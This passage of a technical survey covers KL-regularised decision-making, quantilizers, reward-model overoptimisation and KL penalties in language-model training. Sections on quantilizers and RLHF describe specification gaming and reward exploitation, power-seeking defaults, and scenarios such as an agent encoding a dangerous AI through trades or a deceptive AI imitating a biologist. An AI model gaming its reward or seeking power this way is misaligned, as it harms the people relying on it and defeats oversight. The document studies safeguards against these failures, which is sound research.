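An agent whose habits follow its past choices can reach the same point gradually. Suppose the commuter has α = 1 and each week's considered choices become the next week's habit. In the third week, the commuter takes the tram 59.8 percent of the time, as someone with α = 3 would immediately. The relative entropy of a decision is 0.12 nats in the first week, 0.28 in the second and 0.30 in the third, compared with 2.49 nats for a direct move from the original habit. The expected numbers of draws are 6.1,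 4.3 and 2.3, compared with 59.8 for the direct move. Bhole and colleagues show that repeatedly solving the KL-penalised problem, with the latest policy as the new reference each time, recovers the solution of the original control problem without the penalty.

### People under time pressure

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the theory on 30 people recruited online. Participants saw a ring of six patches, each with black and white circles, and had to choose the colours of three circles in the centre so that every patch contained at least one match. Each puzzle encoded a logical formula, which one of the eight possible answers satisfied. Participants practised four puzzles over 90 trials of 10 seconds each, then did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, including 15 with a fifth puzzle they had not practised. A signal appeared one second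 before each trial ended, but participants did not know its length in advance.

For each person, Ortega and Stocker fitted one α for each duration and one utility for each answer to each puzzle. The prior was the person's overall frequency of choosing each answer. The fitted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average relative entropy of only 0.035 bits. With less time, choices moved towards the person's habitual answers. In the practised puzzles, the correct answer had the highest fitted utility.

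A model with a uniform prior had an average error of 0.050 bits. At a single duration the two models would fit equally well, because the utilities could be adjusted to account for any habit. Their fits differ because, as time gets shorter, the uniform model predicts that choices become evenly spread, while the other predicts a return to habit. The comparison therefore tests the part of the theory that matters most here, though the prior came from the same trials that the model had to explain.

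The fitted α rose by roughly equal amounts each time the duration doubled. Rejection sampling predicts a similar pattern if time is proportional to the number of draws. In the commuter example, 3, 6, 12 and 24 draws correspond to an α of about 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9. If people instead kept the best of n draws, α would grow almost in proportion to time. But Ortega and Stocker used only three durations, too few to identify the procedure people follow.

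The result for the unpractised puzzle is weaker. This puzzle was one of the practised ones with its colours reversed, but participants' fitted utilities for it were fairly flat. Ortega and Stocker take this as evidence that people had not learned its solution. However, to avoid zero frequencies, they added one to the count of every combination of puzzle, duration and answer. For this puzzle, that added 24 counts to each person's 15 real ones, which would flatten the fitted utilities even if participants had a clear preference.

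The experiment also doesn't cover people who can plan around a deadline. Someone who knows that only a second remains may use a different strategy from someone with a minute, and Ortega and Stocker acknowledge that their model leaves out such reasoning. They kept the trial lengths hidden so that participants couldn't plan around them.

### Relative entropy is not computation

The main objection to the theory is that relative entropy compares two distributions, while the computation required depends on how the agent gets from one to the other. A machine that always takes an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the default is far from the default but performs no calculation. A hard calculation can also have a very small relative entropy. The answer to a yes-or-no question diverges from an even prior by at most 0.693 nats, even if finding it takes years. If someone already leaning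 strongly towards "yes" concludes after an hour's work that the answer is yes, the relative entropy is close to zero.

The puzzles in Ortega and Stocker's experiment belong to a family that illustrates the same point. If a logical formula has 100 yes-or-no variables and a single solution, moving from a uniform prior to the solution takes 100 bits, or 69 nats. A standard algorithm finds the solution in time proportional to the formula's length when every clause contains two variables, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case when clauses contain three. The relative entropy is the same in both problems because the prior and the final choice are the same. The participants may not have been solving formulas at all, however. Fewer than two bits were enough to tell the practised puzzles apart, and Ortega and Stocker think people probably learned to recognise them by their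 visual features.

The theory assumes that costs add across stages, which is not always true of real search. A lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, so opening it from a uniform prior takes 9.2 nats, whether or not each dial clicks at the right digit. With clicks, random guessing takes 10 tries per dial on average, or 40 altogether, because the agent can finish one dial before starting the next. Without them, there are no intermediate stages to finish, so the numbers of guesses multiply and the average is 10,000.

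Replacing relative entropy with another divergence does not solve this problem. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) formulates the trade-off with a general processing cost C(p, p₀), where p₀ is the prior and p is the posterior. Any cost that depends only on these two distributions is the same for both locks.

Relative entropy can be defended as a lower limit for agents that can only choose among draws from their prior, since they need at least exp(KL) draws on average. The limit applies to both locks as long as the agent guesses whole combinations, but an agent that can listen for clicks or run an algorithm is not bound by it. Solving the 100-variable formula by guessing would take about 10³⁰ draws, while the algorithm for two-variable clauses needs only a few hundred steps.

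Another reply uses Ortega and Braun's conversion factors. A nat may require more resources in one task than in another, just as turning a train takes more effort than turning a coin, so α can account for the difference between an easy formula and a hard one. The theory can still predict how choices in a given task change as resources grow, which is what Ortega and Stocker tested. However, researchers have to estimate α separately for each task, and the number of nats no longer shows which of two tasks requires more thought. Ortega and Braun left it to future work to relate their resource costs to the time and memory that algorithms need.

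The theory also supports a more modest claim, that relative entropy measures how far deliberation shifts an agent's choices from the default. On that interpretation, a KL budget limits how far the agent can act on its conclusions, but not how much it searches to reach them. A limit on computing time restricts the search, but still allows the agent to follow a simple rule that is very unlikely under the default.

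## Quantilizers and the stricter limit on likelihood ratios

A KL budget limits an average, so an agent can stay within it while making a few outcomes hundreds of thousands of times as likely as before. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that cannot do this. She published the idea in 2015 and presented it at a 2016 workshop as *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

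A quantilizer ranks its possible actions by a stated utility and samples from the best fraction f of a trusted default distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, suggests a default in which each action has the probability that a human would take it. With f = 1 the agent follows the default, and as f approaches zero it takes the best action that the default allows.

### The bound on harm

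Write p(a) for the default probability of action a and u(a) for the quantilizer's. Each action in the best fraction gets probability p(a)/f and every other action gets zero, except that an action straddling the boundary gets only the probability that remains, which is less than p(a)/f. For every action, therefore,

u(a) ≤ p(a)/f

Now let c(a) be any harm that the stated utility leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

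Σ u(a) c(a) ≤ (1/f) Σ p(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/f times the default's, or ten times for f = 0.1. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is, provided the harm is non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

Taylor's optimality theorem states that no other agent with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Suppose an agent makes some action a* more than 1/f times as likely as the default does. If all the harm comes from a*, the agent's expected harm is more than 1/f times the default's. An agent that satisfies the guarantee for every possible harm must therefore keep u(a) ≤ p(a)/f everywhere. The quantilizer maximises expected utility under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

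The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the harm except its expected size under the default. A designer who knows which actions are harmful can do better by ruling them out.

### Truncation and tilting compared

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant to raise this month's sales. The stated utility counts only sales, so it leaves out the harm from fake reviews, which the owner would value at 20 if asked. The table compares a quantilizer with two exponentially tilted policies. The first tilted policy has the same relative entropy from the default as the quantilizer (ln 10), and the second has the same largest ratio u/p (10).

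| Action | Stated utility | Default | Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | Tilting, same KL | Tilting, same largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40% | 0% | 7.1% | 26.9% |
| Rearrange the window | 1 | 30% | 0% | 9.5% | 26.4% |
| Offer a discount | 2 | 20% | 0% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Advertise | 3 | 9% | 90% | 9.3% | 13.6% |
| Post fake reviews | 10 | 1% | 10% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| **Average stated utility** | | 1.07 | 3.70 | 6.87 | 2.13 |
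| **Average after the harm** | | 0.87 | 1.70 | −5.67 | 0.13 |

Tilting gets the most stated utility for a given KL divergence. Here it does so by making fake reviews 63 times as likely. If no action may become more than 10 times as likely, the quantilizer gets more stated utility than tilting, because it makes both advertising and fake reviews 10 times as likely.

The quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions by stated utility. If the stated utility of fake reviews rose from 10 to 1,000, it would still choose them 10 percent of the time. A tilted policy with a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence would almost always choose them.

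The owner can use the guarantee to choose f. Here the stated utility exceeds the true one by 0.2 on average under the default, so the quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average stated utility minus 0.2/f. This lower limit is highest, at 1.90, when f = 0.3. It falls to 1.70 at f = 0.1 and to −10 at f = 0.01, where the assistant always posts fake reviews.

### The largest ratio and the average one

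Relative entropy averages log(u/p) over what the agent does, and the chi-squared divergence averages u/p − 1. A quantilizer limits the largest value of u/p. The three quantities always come in the same order:

KL(u||p) ≤ log( 1 + χ²(u||p) ) ≤ log( largest u/p )

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second because an average never exceeds the maximum. For a quantilizer, u/p is 1/f wherever the agent goes, so all three quantities equal log(1/f). But the limits they place on other policies are very different. The next table gives the highest probability any policy could assign to a harmful event when each quantity in turn is capped at ln 10.

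| Default probability | KL capped | Chi-squared capped | Largest ratio capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.30% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.0095% | 0.000001% |

With f = 0.1, a harm with a default probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000, whereas a KL budget of the same size allows one in five. An agent under the KL budget can offset a huge ratio on rare actions with ratios slightly below one on everything else. A cap on the largest ratio rules out this offsetting, so the limit on a harm's probability falls in proportion to its default probability.

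The cap also limits expected loss when losses are heavy-tailed, which a KL budget does not do. If losses follow the earlier power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ with a mean of 1.5, and the largest ratio is capped at 10, the worst policy draws only from the top tenth of losses, and its expected loss is 3.2.

Best-of-n sampling also caps the likelihood ratio. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its default probability. The best of ten draws therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with f = 0.1, but its average rank is lower, at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer.

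### Repeated choices

The bound covers one decision. If an agent quantilizes each of several decisions separately, the ratios multiply, and a sequence of n choices can become up to (1/f)^n times as likely as under the default. With f = 0.1, a sequence of six choices that has a one-in-a-million chance under the default can become certain.

Taylor's example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, and by default tosses a coin to decide which. Another computer records each sale as a one and each purchase as a zero, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The trader could choose its trades so that the record is the code for a dangerous AI. Each trade would be only twice as likely as under the default, but the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

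If harm adds up from one decision to the next, quantilizing each decision separately keeps the total expected harm to at most 1/f times the default's. This bound can fail when harm depends on the combination of decisions. In a smaller example of Taylor's, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games, and its utility is the sum. Quantilizing each game separately with f = 1/8 makes both numbers at least 0.875. If only such pairs cause harm, this multiplies the expected harm by 64. Quantilizing the two games together selects pairs whose sum is at least 1.5 and multiplies the expected harm by at most 8.

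Treating a whole sequence as one action restores the bound but leaves little room for improvement. Over 1,000 such games, the default total averages 500. Quantilizing each game separately with f = 0.1 raises the average to 950, while sampling from the best tenth of complete sequences raises it to only about 516.

### Kosoy's extension

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a compromise for Markov decision problems in 2018. The unknown harm is a penalty on states that accumulates over time with the same discounting as the reward. Its expected discounted value under the reference policy is at most 1. The agent looks for the policy that does best when an adversary chooses the penalty after seeing the policy.

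Let μ and μ₀ again be the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference policy, here over states only. The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio μ/μ₀. Kosoy's agent therefore maximises

expected reward − η × ( largest value of μ(x)/μ₀(x) )

where η is the weight on the penalty. If η is the average amount by which the stated reward exceeds the true one under the reference policy, the result is a lower limit on true reward. For the shop assistant, who makes a single decision, η = 0.2 gives the same trade-off as before, with a best ratio of 1/0.3.

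With several steps, the solution is generally no longer "the best fraction" of anything, because an agent can choose only visiting frequencies that some policy could produce. Kosoy proved that the best policy needs only the current state to choose an action when the discounting is geometric, and that linear programming can find this policy in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it usually has to randomise, and which policy is best depends on where the process starts.

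This ratio doesn't shrink when an event is brief, unlike the relative entropy between visited states. If an agent turns a one-in-100 event into a certainty, the ratio for that state is 100 even if the event lasts only one step.

The extension still assumes that harm can be assigned to individual states. In the trading example, it helps only if the state includes the record of past trades. But if the state includes the full history, the ratio for a late state equals the ratio for the whole sequence, and the agent is again restricted to small improvements.

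### Carey's experiments

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests quantilizers on three simulated tasks where optimising a proxy reward goes wrong. In the first, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right, so the optimiser parks on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward, so the optimiser leans until it falls over. In the third, a pinball player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The proxy is the game's score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for time spent on this trick.

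The default in each task was a set of recorded human attempts (901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball). Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the highest-ranked fraction f, with f ranging from 0.5 to 0.01 and five random seeds for each setting. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy.

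Quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks. For the robot, quantilizing with f = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but larger fractions improved little on imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed both only for the robot.

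The theory predicted a different pattern. Taylor's guarantee requires that the omitted part of the reward can never be positive. Pinball was the only task that met this condition, and quantilization didn't help there. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to exact sampling, whereas the networks only approximated the selected recordings. Also, the best 1 percent of 380 games is only about four games. A network trained on so few examples may well behave in ways that no recorded player did, and then the ratio u/p has no limit.

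Carey's theoretical results show that the guarantee depends heavily on the sign of the omitted reward. If actions may also have unstated benefits of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − f)/f. For the shop assistant with f = 0.1, unstated benefits of up to 1 would lower it from 1.70 to −7.30. This happens because a default that looks nearly harmless on average may contain some very harmful actions offset by many slightly beneficial ones, and selection may keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Taylor had raised the same concern about ordinary human actions, whose distant consequences may be very good or very bad.

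If the omitted reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between the two. If it has neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

### Harm within the top fraction

The cap limits how much harm grows relative to the default, so its usefulness depends on how much harm the default contains and how highly the harmful actions score. In the shop example, fake reviews have a default probability of 1 percent but the highest stated utility, so a quantilizer with f of 0.01 or less always chooses them. When only harmful actions score highly, no choice of f helps, because a large f includes mediocre actions and a small f leaves only harmful ones.

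One suggestion is to also discard the very top and sample from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. The assistant could skip the best 1 percent of actions and always advertise, for a true utility of 3. This works because fake reviews happen to be the harmful action. If the owner doesn't know that, the worst case is that all the harm comes from advertising, and the guarantee falls from 1.70 to 0.78. Cutting off the top makes sense only if the designer has reason to think errors in the stated utility are concentrated there.

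Others have worried that a clever agent could list thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action and so fill the top fraction with them. If the default comes from human behaviour, the variations share the probability that humans give to the original action, so their total doesn't rise. A uniform default over a list of actions doesn't prevent the problem, because each added variation gets as much probability as any other action on the list.

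Uniform defaults can be a poor choice for another reason. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that decision rules that are easy to redirect towards different goals tend to seek power, including quantilization from a uniform default. If most possible outcomes require the agent to keep its resources and options, then for most goals, most of the top tenth of outcomes do too. MIRI's hope that quantilizers would avoid seizing resources relies on a default under which doing so is bizarre. The answer to the old objection that an agent looking for a good enough plan might build a maximiser and let it take over also depends on the default. If the default builds one with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 does so with probability at most one in 100,000.

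A uniform default can be adequate when errors are few and good options are plentiful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 10,000 states, except in four corrupted states, where the observed reward is falsely 1. The paper's formula puts the threshold at 0.98. About 200 uncorrupted states exceed it, so the agent picks a corrupted one about 2 percent of the time, whereas a maximiser would probably go straight to one. With 200 corrupted states, the threshold falls to 0.86 and the chance rises to about 13 percent.

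### Power against safety

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) questions whether quantilizing gains anything over the default itself. The natural way to build a quantilizer today is to sample many answers from a model of human behaviour and keep one of the best. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a person. Taking more samples makes the system more capable only by selecting outputs to which the model assigns low probability, and nobody has evidence that those outputs are safe. They might include the outputs of a deceptive AI imitating a capable biologist.

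Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of draws, so 20 bits take about a million. Using a larger model may take less computation to get better answers. One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of powerful system when the default is safe and the task needs only light selection, not to make generative models safer. The commenter thought the harm already present in the training data was a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off, and suggested that training a second model on the selected answers could reduce the computation.

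Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its default answers gradually improve. This gives up the bound on the likelihood ratio, because if each round keeps the best half of the outputs as the next default, the ratio to the original default can reach 1,024 after ten rounds. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms deliberately repeat this kind of selection to converge on the best action.

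### A maximiser with a short message

LessWrong's *Quantilization* index of forum posts includes a more radical criticism from 2021, in which the user itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer with f = 2^(−n) is equivalent to a perfect maximiser that has to describe its strategy in about n bits.

The argument runs in both directions. If the default favours strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a default probability of roughly 2^(−n), and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller f does at least as well. In the other direction, a pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of samples from the default. About one in 2^n of them is in the top fraction, so the maximiser can specify a good one with its number, which takes about n bits. The critic notes that safety researchers had already judged that restricting a machine's output was insufficient, and concludes that quantilizers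 are insufficient too.

But the argument compares only how well the two agents score on the stated utility. A maximiser that can send 20 bits may use them to name one harmful strategy every time, whereas a quantilizer chooses that strategy at most 1/f times as often as the default does. The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of bits. A constant of ten bits changes f by a factor of about 1,000, which is large when f is 0.1 and the message is 3.3 bits long.

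A commenter on the post described a case where the equivalence is reassuring. If a robot's default is to imitate people, a quantilizer with f = 1/4 is roughly a superintelligence that can output only two bits, used as the random seed for a simulated person. It can only pick one of four things the person might have done. Whether a short message is dangerous depends on the options its bits select from.

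### Later forms of soft optimisation

Researchers now use "soft optimisation" for the broader aim of pursuing a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Proposals in the LessWrong index include Abram Demski's recursive quantilizers (2018 and 2020) and SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig announced in 2023 to design AI that satisfies goals "without over-doing it". The index describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

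A related variant starts with a fixed distribution over possible utility functions and maximises a lower bound on true utility. As with an ordinary quantilizer, the answer is a rescaled part of the default, but the theory determines how large that part is, so the designer doesn't have to pick f by hand. Planning remains difficult because a plan made of individually likely actions may be very unlikely as a whole, and there was only a hope that approximate ways of splitting up a plan would preserve the guarantee.

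Forethought, a research group, favours risk-averse AI systems instead. Such a system has diminishing marginal utility, so each further gain is worth less to it than the last. It still maximises expected utility, so it has no built-in limit on how far it departs from a default. When a reader asked about quantilizers, Forethought called the idea "cool" but said that how to train one was an open problem.

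Recent results on proxy rewards apply to quantilizers even when the papers don't mention them by name. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analysed exactly the selection that a quantilizer performs, so in their heavy-tailed example a smaller f makes the agent worse. Taylor's bound still holds there, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2026. Best-of-n sampling, which caps the likelihood ratio at n, was near-optimal, giving up little reward compared with exponential tilting. However, the cap was loose when n was large. With n = 10,000, a one-in-a-million answer could appear up to 1 percent of the time.

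## KL penalties in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. This makes it a convenient case of Todorov's problem. The state is the text so far, the passive dynamics are the next-token probabilities of the base model (the model before the training in question), and the controlled dynamics are those of the trained model. Adding a token has only one possible result, so a penalty on actions equals the penalty on transitions, and no randomness in the environment can be mistaken for control.

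Write y for a complete text, r(y) for its reward, π₀ for the base model and π for the trained one. Training aims to maximise

E_π[ r(y) ] − λ KL(π||π₀)

where most papers on language models write β for the price λ. By the chain rule, a developer can apply the penalty token by token. The optimum is again an exponentially tilted default:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z

Let z(s) be the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's completions of the partial text s. The optimal model gives the next token a the probability π₀(a|s) z(s+a) / z(s), so z is Todorov's desirability.

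Suppose a base model opens an answer with "Sure" 70 percent of the time and "Well" 30 percent. It writes a good answer 20 percent of the time after "Sure" and 50 percent after "Well". Good answers have a reward of 1, other answers have a reward of 0, and λ is 0.5. A good answer has a weight of e², or 7.39, which gives desirabilities of 2.28 for "Sure" and 4.19 for "Well". The optimal model opens with "Well" 44 percent of the time, and its share of good answers rises from 29 to 75 percent, with a divergence of 0.45 nats from the base model.

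Nobody can calculate z for a real model, because there are too many possible texts to average over. Developers instead approximate the optimal model by adjusting the network's weights with reinforcement learning. Changes in value can also be calculated from an optimal model's probabilities, because λ log(π/π₀) for a token equals the amount by which that token raised the value of the text. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses this to score the individual steps of an AI agent's work.

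### Melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the penalty from Todorov's work to sequence models. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze one copy as the default, and trained another with the penalty and rewards for following rules of music theory. In the original network's melodies, 63 percent of notes were excessively repeated. After training, almost none were, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 6 percent to about 70 percent or more. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. Its notes were about as probable under the original network as notes picked at random.

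Listeners clearly preferred the new melodies to the original network's. They did not hear any from the network trained on the rules alone, so their ratings are better evidence for the value of the rules than for that of the penalty.

The second task was to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules. Jaques and colleagues noticed that a model could exploit the reward by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added separate penalties for both. The final model still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 percent, but their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon was very common under the default, so a KL penalty did little to discourage it.

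Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, credits Ziegler and colleagues with introducing the objective to language model fine-tuning in 2019. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. It then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a KL penalty.

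### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offered a reason for the penalty when its purpose was not widely understood. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the text with the highest reward. They regard this as a flaw even when the reward is perfect, because the model loses its variety and can no longer express uncertainty.

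Their alternative takes the equivalence that Kappen and colleagues showed for control and applies it to text. Maximising the penalised reward means getting as close as possible to π*, a Bayesian posterior with the base model as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood. In the example above, the prior odds of a good answer are 29 to 71, and the reward multiplies them by 7.39 to give posterior odds of about 3 to 1. A smaller λ makes the reward count as stronger evidence.

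This interpretation separates the mistake of choosing the wrong target from the mistake of failing to reach it. It also shows that one can reach the target without training, by drawing samples from the base model and discarding or reweighting them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the same equivalence to imitate reinforcement learning in agents that are available only as black boxes.

Korbak and colleagues go further and attribute the success of RLHF to minimising divergence rather than maximising reward. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, while a method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. This is a good argument about why the text stays fluent and varied, but it doesn't show that the result is what anyone wants. The posterior depends on the reward model's ratings as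 evidence, and if the model overrates a text, the update favours that text as strongly as if the rating were right.

They also did not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during RLHF. The earlier results suggest part of the answer, since a tilted policy raises expected reward by exactly σ√(2 KL) when the reward is normally distributed under the default with standard deviation σ.

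### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a model moves away from its default. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 series model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

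The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π||π₀), these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and on the size of the proxy (β is not the KL penalty coefficient). The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came at larger d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

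Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment, in which they varied it. A higher penalty gave more proxy reward at a given divergence but no measurable gain in gold reward. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping early, so it did not steer the model towards better answers. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

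Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised. Their reasons match the examples of the dust and the decisive vote.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It found that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, more divergence brings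 no further gain without more data. Because the data term is logarithmic, matching each additional nat of KL requires multiplying the number of comparisons by a constant factor.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

Much recent training doesn't use a reward model. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can check the final answer, and developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The most common algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its original form includes a KL penalty.

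*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the KL penalty. The paper argues briefly that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, whereas a model learning to reason at length has to move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. The rule-based reward also removes one reason for a penalty, since there is no reward model to exploit.

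DAPO, which removed the KL penalty, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 points. The published breakdown divides the gain among five other changes and has no row for removing the penalty, so it isn't evidence that removal helped. Even so, *UloRL* (2025) also drops the KL term for training on very long outputs, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets every KL coefficient to zero.

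DAPO keeps another restraint, which GRPO inherited from the older algorithm PPO. Once an update has made a token 20 percent more likely than it was under the model that generated the samples, the algorithm stops rewarding further increases. DAPO raises this threshold to 28 percent so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise faster. The restraint limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can move from the base model over thousands of updates, because the comparison is always with a recent version of the model.

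Some direct comparisons favour keeping the KL penalty. In *APO* (2025), which trained models that handle both images and text, the version without the penalty learned faster but later got worse, while the penalised version kept improving and did better on general benchmarks. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that the penalty kept the model's choices from narrowing too early and made scores on recorded tasks a better predictor of success on live ones.

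The base model may account for some of the disagreement. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that a KL penalty preserves variety and helps generalisation when the base model is already capable, but hinders learning when the base model is weak. The penalty's effect also depends on the subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its version of GRPO but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

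### Estimating the divergence

Some of the conflicting results may come from the way the penalty is calculated. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate the divergence from the tokens the model happens to write. If ρ is the base model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's, the usual estimators are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

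Averaged over the current model's samples, k1 and k3 both give KL(π||π₀), and k3 has the advantage that it is never negative. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) works through the cases. Subtracting k1 from the reward, weighted by the price, gives the right gradient. Placing k1 in the loss function and differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives, on average,

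Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

so the penalty adds noise and nothing else.

GRPO puts k3, an estimator of KL(π||π₀), in the loss. When tokens are sampled from π, the expected gradient of k3 at each token is −Σ π₀ ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π₀||π). Standard GRPO therefore reports an estimate of KL(π||π₀) but penalises KL(π₀||π).

The difference is greatest for tokens whose probability is far lower under the current model than under the base model. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 10 percent and the current model gives it 0.01 percent. If that token is sampled, k3 pushes its probability up with a weight of 1,000, where k1 in the reward would use a weight of 6.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such large weights. Its correction multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. The gradient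 then includes the effect of changing the model on how often it produces each token, which removes the bias.

The best estimator still depends on the application. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 on Sudoku puzzles, using language models that fill in a text over several passes. Training with k1 collapsed midway, the exponential term in k3 caused problems, and k2 was stable. Studies that compare GRPO with and without "the KL penalty" may therefore be testing a different penalty from the one in the formula.

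### Loss of variety

Models trained with verifiable rewards get better at answering correctly on the first try, but often worse at finding a correct answer in k tries, which is measured by pass@k. Their pass@k sometimes falls below the base model's. Dymetman explains why a KL penalty may not prevent this, though one would expect it to.

When answers are either right or wrong, every policy that is always right earns the same reward, whether it produces one solution or a thousand. Among these policies, the KL penalty favours the one closest to the base model. As λ approaches zero, the tilted optimum approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In principle, a right-or-wrong reward therefore caps how much more likely any answer can become, as a quantilizer does. If the base model is right 29 percent of the time, no answer becomes more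 than about 3.4 times as likely, however small λ is.

A real network can usually only approximate that ideal, and a low penalty weight λ then favours the wrong approximation. In one of Dymetman's examples there are three correct answers and two incorrect ones. One candidate policy is right 93 percent of the time and keeps nearly the ideal mix of correct answers. Another is right 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 percent of cases. When λ is below about 0.064, the second policy scores better on the penalised objective. Lowering λ to gain accuracy thus pushes the model towards repeating a few answers.

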